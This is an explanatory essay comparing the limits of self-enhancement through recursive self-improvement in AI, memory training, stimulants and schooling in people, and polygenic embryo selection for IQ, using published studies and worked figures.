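# Limits on self-enhancement in people, organisations and self-modifying AI

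## What self-enhancement is, and why access to one's own code might matter

Self-enhancement is any deliberate change by which a person, an organisation or a program raises its own general ability to solve problems. People attempt it through memory training, stimulant drugs and schooling. Companies attempt it by reorganising a factory floor or buying better design tools, and some programs now edit their own code. Sometimes a gain also makes the system better at producing the next one, which is called recursive self-improvement.

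Mild forms of recursion are common. A student who learns how to study learns everything afterwards a little faster. A company that hires a good recruiter gets better staff, some of whom may be even better recruiters. But neither the student nor the company keeps improving faster and faster. The gains come slowly, and most level off. Why would anyone expect an AI to be different?

People usually argue that access to code matters because an AI is a program, and a capable enough program could read and rewrite its own code, which nobody can do with a brain. Some critics reply that organisations already do something close to this. AI companies now treat this as a practical issue. In June 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a document in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development" as its reason for limiting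 Claude's help with certain requests.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the best-known form of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good used the term "intelligence explosion" for this recursive self-improvement, which would leave human intelligence far behind in a short time.

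Three years earlier, Good had described the mechanics more concretely in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, and then a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, "teach it its own construction" and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that the date would be 1978. He thought it more likely than not that machines had no ceiling, but if they did, the main hope of explosive progress would be "specially bred men and women".

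Neither version requires a machine to read its own program. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and declined to guess what principles would be used in later machines designed by other machines. His argument depends on a machine's skill at design, which it can have without being able to inspect its own workings.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the reasoning as a proof by induction. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human, AI₀ its creator (a person or a machine), and δ the gap in intelligence between them. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that exceeds AIₙ in intelligence by at least δ. Suppose that each system will create the next unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention stops it. If δ is a ratio, so that each system is at least a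 fixed percentage more intelligent than its maker, the series eventually passes any chosen multiple of human intelligence.

The induction is sound, and nearly all the doubt is about the step from one system to the next. That step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next and 2.5% in the one after that. In that last case, every generation improves on its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

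Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. *Against the singularity hypothesis* splits singularity claims into a quantity that grows, an acceleration in its growth, and a resulting break in human history. A system could improve itself recursively for years without either the acceleration or the break.

### Seed AI

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed a narrower idea that depends much more on the program's access to itself. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on the online forum LessWrong, credits him with the term "seed AI" and defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Source code is a program's written instructions, which a programmer or another program can read and edit line by line.

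Yudkowsky divides any improvement process into an improver, which finds, makes and tests changes, and a content base, which the improver changes. In human history, the content base is culture and the improver is the brain. Knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the brain has stayed roughly the same. In evolution, the content base is genes and the improver is natural selection, which never gets more intelligent. Yudkowsky calls such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base directly raise the improver's intelligence, and Yudkowsky held that no known process in nature works like that.

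People fall short of it, on this account, partly because they have poor access to themselves. Someone can remember a birthday party but cannot observe the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as it stores the event. Yudkowsky writes that we can have thoughts about our thoughts, "but not thoughts about individual neurons". An AI might not have this limitation. Its makers could even give it a sense for code, comparable to human vision, so that it would perceive the structure of a program that a human programmer has to work out piece by piece.

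Yudkowsky was describing a design that nobody had built, and he hedged his claims more than later retellings tend to. He said human programmers would do nearly all the improving in the early stages, and that "exponential bootstrapping from an unintelligent core" was not something to count on.

The reason becomes clear from the stages Yudkowsky expected a self-improving program to pass through. At first it has a fixed set of tricks and stops improving once it has applied them everywhere. A program that searches for improvements can go further, but it needs exponentially more computing power for each equal step. A better one can always find some small improvement, but it depends on its human programmers for any change large enough to open up new kinds of improvement. Self-improvement sustains itself only when the program's own changes make it clever enough to find improvements it couldn't find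 before.

An optimising compiler shows how a self-improvement loop can stall at the bottom of this scale. A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program faster. It can work on its own source code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that this would probably yield a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The figures are illustrative, but the mechanism is familiar to programmers. The gains stop because the faster compiler applies the same optimisations as the slower one, so even complete access to one's own code is not sufficient for continued self-improvement.

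### Better at a task, better at improving, or a better successor

Discussions of self-improvement often conflate three achievements. A pianist who practises a sonata gets better at a task. An experienced pianist also learns a new piece faster than a beginner does, so years of practice have improved the ability to improve. That recursion is shallow, because learning pieces faster does little to help the pianist invent better methods of practice, and even less to help them invent methods of inventing those. Finally, a pianist who teaches a pupil to play better than they do has produced a better successor, without necessarily improving themselves.

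Good distinguished between improving oneself and building a successor as early as 1962. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. Yampolskiy finds the distinction hard to maintain in software, because after enough rewrites hardly any of the original code remains, so a self-improving program is in effect trying to create a different system that is better at achieving the same goals.

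Good's argument holds either way, because it requires only a chain of successors. In practice, though, an AI that rewrites a working part of itself might see the result within minutes, while an AI that helps to build a successor works roughly as a human researcher does, reading papers, writing code, running experiments and waiting for a new model to finish training. It may be no better able to inspect that model than its human colleagues are, and the new model might not share its aims.

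Yampolskiy would call a self-improvement process direct if the system makes all its own modifications, and indirect if the process works through a team of people and programs. Human scientists who write AI software with ever better tools already come close to the indirect kind, but he does not count this as self-improvement because the scientists stay the same. He also excludes buying more hardware, such as extra memory, because it makes a system run better without making it better at improving itself. Engineering a faster type of memory would count.

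### What there is to change

The parts of a present-day language model differ greatly in how readable they are. The source code that runs the model can set out the whole calculation in a few hundred lines, which a programmer can follow. But almost everything the model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A program can copy the weights, alter any one of them and restore the original exactly, but it cannot find a passage on long division in them and correct a mistake there. Although researchers have worked out what some groups of weights do, they are still far from being able to read weights as a programmer reads code.

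The scaffold is ordinary code around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way of working. It is readable and easy to edit. The training process consists of the data, the practice tasks, the scoring rules and the program that adjusts the weights. Its code is readable too, but the effect of a change shows only after a training run. All of this runs on hardware.

The idea of an AI that reads its own source and understands every line is therefore a fairly accurate description of its access to the scaffold and training code, but a poor one for the weights, which hold most of its ability. LessWrong's *Recursive self-improvement* similarly lists neural networks among the architectures for which self-improvement would be harder than for a system designed for the purpose.

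Some parts of a person are also easier to change than others. Knowledge can change in an afternoon, and habits over months. A drug alters brain chemistry for some hours. Adults cannot, for practical purposes, change their own genes, and can only try to influence those of their children. Ordinary reproduction offers no obvious way to do this, and Chalmers notes that getting better at it would not make our children geniuses. He expects brain enhancement to run into limits as long as a biological core remains, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may also limit what is possible.

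An organisation can change its members, routines, structure and tools. A routine is a settled way of doing things, often held in habits that nobody has written down, so a firm may be unable to read its own routines, much as a person cannot read their own neurons. But a firm can replace the people who run it, including those in charge of improving it, and an individual can do nothing comparable.

Alexey Turchin's *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts around 30 sublevels at which an AI could improve, from hardware up to the master algorithm. He expects returns to shrink at each sublevel but thinks that gains at different levels could multiply. Thirty gains of 10% would multiply to a factor of about 17 if they were independent and no single bottleneck held back the rest.

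### Seven questions for any case

One can put the same questions to a student taking stimulants, a textile mill and a program that edits its own files.

1. What does the system change? Editing a scaffold and retraining the weights are both "self-modification", and they have little else in common.
2. Can the improver inspect the part in question? Without inspection it has to try things and watch what happens.
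3. Can it make the change, and can it undo it? A program can save a copy of itself first. A firm that has dismissed its best engineers may never get the same team back.
4. How does anyone test the change? For a system with one job this can be easy. For a general one it is hard, because, as Yampolskiy points out, an improvement in one area may come with a loss in another.
5. What is the generation time, that is, how long does it take to go once round the loop, from one version to the next that can itself do the improving? For changes to human genes the answer is decades, since a child has to grow up before joining the research. For a program it could be hours, and a gain in the improver's speed would shorten the rounds that follow.
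6. Does the gain help to make the next one? Yudkowsky's essay *Recursion Magic* uses the phrase "reinvestable improvement" for gains that go into better tools for making still better tools. Faster office work does not count.
7. What stopped or slowed the process? It may have run out of ideas, money or time, or the system may have become too complicated to manage. Good raised this last possibility in a note to his 1962 essay: a brain above a certain size might face insuperable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence, such as the size of head that a body can carry.

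## Memory training and stimulant drugs in healthy adults

Psychologists have tested whether healthy adults can become more intelligent through weeks of mental practice or by taking a pill that changes brain chemistry within an hour or two. Most of the debate about practice concerns working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind and work with them, as when adding up a restaurant bill without paper.

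### The dual n-back experiments

People with a larger working memory tend to score higher on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems without drawing on earlier knowledge. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, Clark, Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2017) explain that this may be because both abilities depend on a single limited supply of attention, which caps how many items a person can hold in memory and how many relations between items they can track while reasoning. If so, training that raised the cap should improve both abilities.

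The best-known exercise is the dual n-back task. A square appears in one of eight places on a screen while a recorded voice reads out a letter, and three seconds later another square and letter follow. The player presses one key if the square is where it was n steps earlier, and another if the letter is the same as it was then. This is easy at n = 1, but at n = 4 the player has to remember the last four positions and letters, and update both lists every three seconds. The program raises n when the player does well and lowers it when they do badly, so the task stays hard.

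Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008), in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, reported that dual n-back training raised fluid intelligence. Students at the University of Bern trained for 8, 12, 17 or 19 sessions of about half an hour. They improved more than untrained students on matrix puzzles, in which the solver works out the missing shape in a grid, and those who trained for longer gained more. Whether a student had trained accounted for 7% of the variation in final intelligence scores, according to figures in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*. Earlier attempts to raise general ability had mostly failed, so the result drew wide attention, and several companies added the exercise to their brain-training programs.

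Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, examined the 2008 paper before trying to repeat its result. The 2008 paper combined four small experiments, some with only seven or eight people in a group. The 8-session students took a different intelligence test from the rest, and the 19-session students had 20 minutes for theirs while the 12- and 17-session students had 10. The two shorter programmes showed no significant benefit when analysed separately, so the apparent rise in benefit with more training could equally be two experiments that found an effect and two that didn't. A larger follow-up by Jaeggi's group in 2010 found a clear gain on one matrix test, but on a second the trained students' gain did not differ significantly from the untrained students'.

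Both papers also compared dual n-back with doing nothing. People who have spent weeks on a demanding programme may expect to do better on the final test and try harder at it, even if their intelligence has not changed. An active control group guards against this by following an equally demanding programme that should not affect the ability being tested, so that both groups put in the same effort and have similar expectations.

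Redick and colleagues used both an active and a passive control group. They gave 24 young adults 20 sessions of dual n-back and another 29 people 20 sessions of a visual search task, in which they had to identify which way a letter F faced among Es and Ts. A third group of 20 did no training. Everyone took 17 tests of reasoning, multitasking, memory, vocabulary and speed before training, halfway through and at the end. In the dual n-back group, 22 of the 24 reached a higher n in their last session than in their first, but the three groups' gains did not differ significantly on any of the 17 tests. Because the dual n-back group did no better than even the untrained group, the active control cannot explain the lack of benefit in this trial.

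The participants would have judged the training differently. Ten of 23 in the dual n-back group said the study had changed how they carried out daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One reported remembering orders better at work. People who try such a programme on their own have only impressions like these to judge it by.

Psychologists call a gain on tasks similar to the practised ones near transfer, and a gain on tasks unlike them far transfer. Raising general problem-solving ability requires far transfer. The Psychonomic Society's *Working memory workout* illustrates the difference with bench-pressing, which makes people better at bench presses but not at throwing a ball. In *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues found that volunteers improved on memory tasks of the trained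 kind, even with new materials, but not on tests of fluid intelligence. In another controlled trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, the gain at dual n-back was still there six months later, but nothing else had improved.

### What the pooled results show

Researchers usually give the size of such effects in standard deviations, written d or g, and one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale. Redick and colleagues put the 2008 effect at 0.68, or about 10 points, and calculated that their own trial had a better than 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. But the trial could easily have missed a gain of one or two points, and only pooling many trials can settle whether such a small gain exists.

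The pooled analyses disagreed at first. A meta-analysis by Au and colleagues, also titled *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, combined 20 n-back studies and found a small but significant gain in fluid intelligence. A 2013 meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, covering many kinds of memory training, found that the gain depended entirely on the control group. The fullest analysis, *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme, 2016), gathered 145 comparisons from 87 publications. The table gives the average gain on tests of nonverbal ability, which include the matrix puzzles.

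| Analysis | Active controls | Untreated controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, all ages | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 2016, adults | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2016, n-back training only | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The 2016 figures for active controls are small but not zero, and Clark and colleagues explain why. The five largest effects came from studies with fewer than 20 people per group and a single test of reasoning. In four of those five, the control group's scores fell between the first test and the last by more than the trained group's rose. Nobody had an explanation for the fall, and it is hard to see how memory training could have caused it in people who did none. In studies with active controls and at least 20 people per group, the average effect was 0.01, about a seventh of an IQ point.

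Melby-Lervåg and colleagues also found that the studies with the largest gains in working memory were not the ones with the largest gains in other abilities. This is more direct evidence against the shared-cap theory than the lack of an average effect, because the theory predicts that reasoning will improve in step with memory. Clark and colleagues then ran a six-week trial with 76 adults, an active control group and an untreated one. Their statistical method could distinguish evidence of no effect from a failure to find one, and the results favoured no effect on every test.

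Redick and colleagues point to a gap in the original reasoning that may explain these results. Working memory and fluid intelligence share about half of their variation between people, so the other half of each could change independently. A correlation between two abilities also doesn't mean that practising one will improve the other.

### Schooling

Education, a much older intervention, does raise scores on intelligence tests. In 2018 the psychologists Ritchie and Tucker-Drob pooled 142 effect sizes from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* reports their finding that an extra year of education adds roughly one to five IQ points.

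Researchers can't assign children at random to leave school early, but some rules have nearly the same effect. Two children born a few weeks apart may fall on either side of the cut-off date for starting school, so one has had an extra year of school at almost the same age. Governments also sometimes raise the leaving age. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different districts. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes an analysis of more than 100,000 Norwegian men who took an IQ test on entering military service at 19. Each extra year of school raised their scores by 3.7 points on average.

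Ritchie and Tucker-Drob estimate that starting school a year earlier adds 5.23 IQ points, an extra year of basic education adds 2.06, and an extra year of higher education adds 1.20. Each figure comes from a different type of study, so some of the apparent diminishing returns may be due to method.

The university figure is also the least certain. It comes from studies that compare people who had the same IQ score when young but different amounts of later education. Because a single test measures ability imprecisely, those who went on to university were probably a little more able to begin with than others with the same early score, and would have scored higher later anyway. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* allows for this imprecision and finds a smaller benefit from higher education. The comparisons based on birthdays and reforms do not have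 this problem.

The Norwegian data don't show whether schooling raises general intelligence or improves the particular skills that tests measure, because a single IQ score mixes the two. The 2015 study that describes those data examined them separately in about 1,100 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and a range of tests at 70. In the statistical model that fitted best, education improved particular skills directly, without raising the general factor that makes scores on all the tests rise and fall together.

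*Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* notes that schooling mainly trains knowledge and specific skills, though it could improve reasoning indirectly, by teaching better strategies or constantly exercising memory. The evidence that schooling raises general ability is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it raises test scores. The skills are still worth having, especially reading, which makes other learning easier. No one has shown that dual n-back training does this.

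### Stimulants and brain stimulation

Healthy people who take drugs to think better most often use modafinil, which is prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, or methylphenidate or amphetamine, which are prescribed for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Repantis and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials of modafinil and methylphenidate in healthy people and found that neither drug improved every aspect of thinking. Methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention, planning or self-control, according to *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement*. *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil consistently improves attention, even in people who have slept well, but that 31 controlled trials showed no significant change in memory.

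*The impact of neuroscience on society* reports that methylphenidate and amphetamine improve memory mainly in tests of delayed recall. The drugs may therefore help the brain store what it has learned. Part of the benefit may also come from motivation. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, a 2025 review, cites work in which methylphenidate made students find dull mathematical exercises more interesting.

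Most of this research uses simple laboratory tasks, such as remembering where tokens are or pressing a key at a signal. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) instead used the knapsack problem, to get closer to a real problem. The player is given 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and must pick the most valuable set that stays under a weight limit. The obvious method, which computer scientists call the greedy algorithm, is to add items in order of value per unit of weight until no more fit. This gives the right answer in the easiest puzzles. In harder ones, the player must start by finding up to four items that the greedy method would not have put in first.

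Forty adults between 18 and 35 came to the laboratory four times, at least a week apart. On each visit they took methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, in identical capsules, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. Ninety minutes later they tried eight puzzles twice each, with up to four minutes for each attempt.

The drugs made people work harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per puzzle on methylphenidate and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects were smaller and not statistically significant. Despite the extra work, people found the best solution no more often than on placebo, about half the time, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly.

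Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of effort as the value gained per move, and it fell on all three drugs. But making more moves to reach the same final knapsack lowers this measure, even if the extra moves were harmless double-checking. The first full knapsack that people put together is better evidence, since it comes before most of the extra moves. On the drugs, it had fewer items in common with the best solution, which suggests that people were choosing less systematically from the start.

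In Bowman and colleagues' study, people who gained the most value per move with the placebo tended to be below average on the drugs, and those who gained the least tended to be above average. *Pills or Push-Ups?* likewise reports that modafinil and methylphenidate help low performers more than high performers, and that modafinil may impair creative and flexible thinking. Bowman and colleagues gave single doses, at the high end of what doctors prescribe, to people who had not used such drugs before. Their results may not hold for people who take smaller doses regularly, or for work that depends more on long hours than on cleverness.

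Electrical brain stimulation can involve a similar trade-off. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the head pass a weak current through part of the brain. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn new numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect.

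### The evolutionary challenge

One might expect such trade-offs if the brain is already well adjusted. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned this idea into a question about any proposed human enhancement: if the change would be so beneficial, why have people not already evolved that way? They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. A drug that seems to improve memory without any drawback may have a hidden one, because the body could probably have evolved to make something similar. For example, mice genetically engineered to have better memories turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

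The challenge sometimes has a good answer. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) sorts these answers into three kinds.

Conditions may have changed since the brain evolved. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, which was a serious burden for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food. Most people in rich countries now have enough to eat, so a change that gave them more mental energy but burned more calories could now benefit them overall. Concentrating on one thing for hours was also dangerous for people who had to watch for predators, but it is part of an office worker's job.

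Evolution may also have been unable to produce the change. Natural selection works by small steps, and each step has to be useful by itself. The appendix probably does more harm than good, but a smaller one becomes inflamed more easily, so selection could not shrink it away gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation. Other improvements need materials that living things cannot make, such as silicon chips. Even a useful mutation can take a very long time to spread. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation, to go from one in ten thousand to half the population.

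The last kind of answer is that people want something other than to leave as many descendants as possible. Contraceptives are the clearest example. Natural selection would never favour an easy way to switch off one's own fertility, but many people are glad to have one.

Powell and Buchanan objected that the heuristic relies on a false picture of evolution as an optimiser. Bostrom and colleagues reply that overrating evolution only makes the test stricter: it will reject some good ideas, but those that pass should be safer. That seems right, but a greater weakness is that plausible evolutionary explanations are easy to invent and hard to check. The 2021 chapter plausibly suggests that methylphenidate and amphetamine could help people meet the modern demand for concentration. Yet when Bowman's volunteers took those drugs, they worked longer and searched less well. The chapter does warn that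 an idea can pass the test and still fail. It is also more cautious about modafinil, because a drug that lets people sleep less may interfere with functions of sleep that nobody fully understands.

The three answers offer little to an adult who wants to be more intelligent. Intelligence was probably useful to our ancestors too, so the difference between their needs and our wishes only partly explains why we don't have more of it. Cheap food and safer births might allow larger brains, but the interventions Bostrom and colleagues imagine here would act before birth or in infancy, as would most genetic changes. The remaining option is silicon chips, which most people already use in devices outside the body.

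### Why the gains have not compounded

Gains from training and drugs do little to help produce further gains. Someone who has progressed from 3-back to 5-back on the n-back memory task is no better at designing memory exercises. A stimulant wears off within hours, and the next dose starts from the same baseline. Even if a pharmacologist worked somewhat faster on modafinil, a better drug would still have to go through years of trials. The people who are already best at such work also seem to gain least from the drug.

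Schooling comes closer, because its gains last and some of them make further learning easier. But a child can learn to read only once, and a pupil takes about 20 years to become a teacher or researcher who might improve the schools. Their discoveries go into books and lesson plans, so the next pupils start with a better curriculum but much the same brains. Yudkowsky saw this pattern in human history as a whole.

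Even if someone found a promising change, it would be hard to test. Small gains can compound, provided that people can tell which ones are real. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.68 standard deviations, a simple comparison needs about 35 people in each group. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a gain of 0.1 requires roughly 1,600 people in each group, all attending weeks of sessions. Experimenters also can't return participants to their earlier state before trying something else. Participants remember test questions too, so Redick and colleagues had to split each of their intelligence tests into three versions, some with only five or six questions.

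## Embryo selection for cognitive ability

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must choose which to implant. A few companies now help them pick the one whose DNA predicts the highest IQ. Unlike the effect of a stimulant, any advantage lasts for life, and the person who grows from the embryo can pass part of it on.

### How the selection works

*Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes how an embryologist removes a few cells from the embryo's outer layer five to seven days after fertilisation. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells, and often the parents' DNA, and software combines the results to work out the embryo's genome.

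The next step is to turn the genome into a prediction. In a genome-wide association study, researchers collect DNA and test results from very large numbers of people. At each of millions of positions, they check whether people with one version of the DNA score slightly higher than people with another. No single position matters much, so a polygenic score adds up the effects of many:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

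Here xᵢ is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a particular genetic variant that the embryo has at position i, and βᵢ is the estimated effect of one copy. The clinic implants the embryo with the highest total.

Embryo selection doesn't require knowing how genes build a brain. A position in the genome can help predict cognitive ability merely because it lies close to the DNA that has the effect, since people tend to inherit the two together. Farmers bred better dairy cows for centuries without knowing what a gene was. A laboratory can read an embryo's genome, but nobody could identify the part responsible for arithmetic. Researchers have similar trouble identifying which weights in a language model are responsible for a particular ability.

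Embryo selection picks from embryos that already exist, so parents choosing at random might have picked the best one anyway. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* objects to the marketing phrase "genetic optimization" because selection doesn't create anything.

### How much the best of ten gains

On average, the top-scoring embryo has this advantage over a randomly chosen one:

gain = E(n) × σ

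σ is the spread (standard deviation) of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos. E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It rises slowly because an extra embryo makes a difference only if it beats all the others.

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among embryos. Selecting the best of ten would then give an expected gain of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 11.5 points. Selecting the best of a hundred would increase the gain only to 18.8 points.

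That spread was optimistic. If a score predicts a share R² of the variation in IQ between people, the spread is σ = 15√(R²/2). Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is halved because siblings have half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population. A spread of 7.5 points therefore requires a score that predicts half of the variation in IQ, and existing scores predict far less.

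Scores can also look better than they are. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a survey of the companies, explains that some early studies confused the effects of genes with the advantages of coming from a well-off group or family. These help predict which of two strangers has the higher IQ, but they are useless for choosing between embryos with the same parents. Researchers therefore need to test a score on pairs of siblings to see whether the one with the higher score does better.

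*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay on a genetics blog, uses such sibling data to estimate that an ideal score of this type could predict at most 14% of the variation in IQ. A score published in 2022 predicted 4.9%. In September 2026 the New York company Nucleus Genomics announced a model that predicts about 19%, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The table applies the formula to each figure.

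| Share of IQ variation predicted | Spread among siblings (σ) | Gain, best of 5 | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Shulman and Bostrom's case) | 7.5 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | 4.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 14% (estimated ceiling) | 4.0 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 |
| 4.9% (published score, 2022) | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time. The best available figure has nearly tripled in the seven years since, but it is still well short of 11.5.

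Nucleus's 19% is higher than the supposed ceiling of 14%. Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure ability. Short tests are noisy, so a genetic score predicts test results less well than it predicts the ability behind them. If 60% of the variation in test results reflects real differences in ability, a genetic score that predicts 12% of the variation in results predicts 20% of the variation in ability. Correcting for noise is legitimate, but corrected and uncorrected figures are not comparable. Nucleus's model may also pick up effects that earlier models missed, because it uses about 7 million genetic variants.

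A gain of 6 or 7 points is an average over many families, and the result for a single child could be very different. One person's IQ score changes by 8 points on average between two tests a month apart, according to the genetics essay. Karavani and colleagues also tested their method on 28 real families with grown-up children, using height, which is easier to predict than intelligence. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average.

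Ten usable embryos is also a generous assumption. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), which represents US fertility doctors, warns in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) that many IVF cycles produce too few embryos for a ranking to matter much, and that the top-ranked embryo may not lead to a birth. With Nucleus's accuracy and ten embryos, the expected gain would drop from 7.1 points to 4.6 if parents had to use the second-ranked embryo.

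### What Nucleus sells

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 with the slogan "Have your best baby". It charges about $6,000, on top of the cost of IVF, to score up to 20 embryos (Komando, 2026, *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*). The scores cover IQ, disease risks and eye colour.

Nucleus also advertises a 14-point difference in IQ, the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest, so it is more useful to compare the highest with an average embryo. That difference is 7.2 points by Nucleus's own method. Komando mentions an outside analysis that put the advantage closer to 5.

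Nucleus tested its predictions on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health database. This is the right kind of test, but the siblings were adults who had not been selected as embryos. The test also provides little evidence about families of other ancestries, for whom polygenic scores tend to be less accurate.

On September 11, 2026, the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, recommended that Nucleus change or drop several claims. It found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The finding is compatible with an average gain of several IQ points, because a method can do better than random choice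 and still usually fail to identify the best embryo.

Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, writes that the start-ups' promises have exposed a divide among scientists. Sceptics worry partly because the effects that go into a score are poorly understood. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* discusses a UK Biobank result in which researchers separated the effects of a person's own genes on their cognitive ability from the associations with genes that their parents carried but did not pass on. The correlation between the two was −0.59, although one would expect it to be positive, since clever parents presumably provide a stimulating home. The essay suggests that some hidden distortion in the data may explain the result. If the effect were real, part of a gain in one generation could reverse in the next.

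### Editing embryos and breeding them in the laboratory

Embryo selection can only choose among combinations of the two parents' genes. Editing an embryo's DNA could add variants that neither parent has, and the child would pass the changes on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that scientists have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, when a successful change will reach every cell of the body.

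Editing for intelligence is much harder than selecting for it. An editor has to know which variants cause the effect, because changing a marker that merely lies near one does nothing. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, it would also take 35 edits to match a 7-point gain from selection, all made correctly and without damage elsewhere in the genome.

Shulman and Bostrom also considered going beyond ordinary selection by growing eggs and sperm from stem cells. Researchers have produced working eggs this way in mice. With human cells, the method would first provide more embryos to choose from. Technicians could also grow eggs from the stem cells of a top-scoring embryo and fertilise them with sperm grown from another couple's top-scoring embryo. They would then score the new embryos and repeat the process, which is called iterated embryo selection and doesn't require anyone to be born between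 rounds.

If each round took six months and added 7 points, five rounds would add 35 points in two and a half years. Five rounds would take more than a century if people had to grow up between them. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years, and thought eggs and sperm made from stem cells could make very large changes possible.

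The 35 points depend on the score staying accurate, which it probably would not. Each round reshuffles the chromosomes and gradually separates the markers from the DNA whose effects they track. By the fifth round, the embryos would have combinations of variants unlike those of anyone in the original studies. With no adults to test along the way, technicians could repeat the same mistake five times before anyone noticed. Each round also has to cross unrelated lines to avoid inbreeding, so families would have to accept a child with 32 genetic ancestors, each contributing about 3% of its genes.

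Iterated selection would be fast, but it would not be recursive while it stayed in the laboratory. The rounds of selection would not themselves improve the geneticists or their scoring method. Gains in cognitive ability could help to produce further gains only after the children had grown up.

### Why the loop is slow

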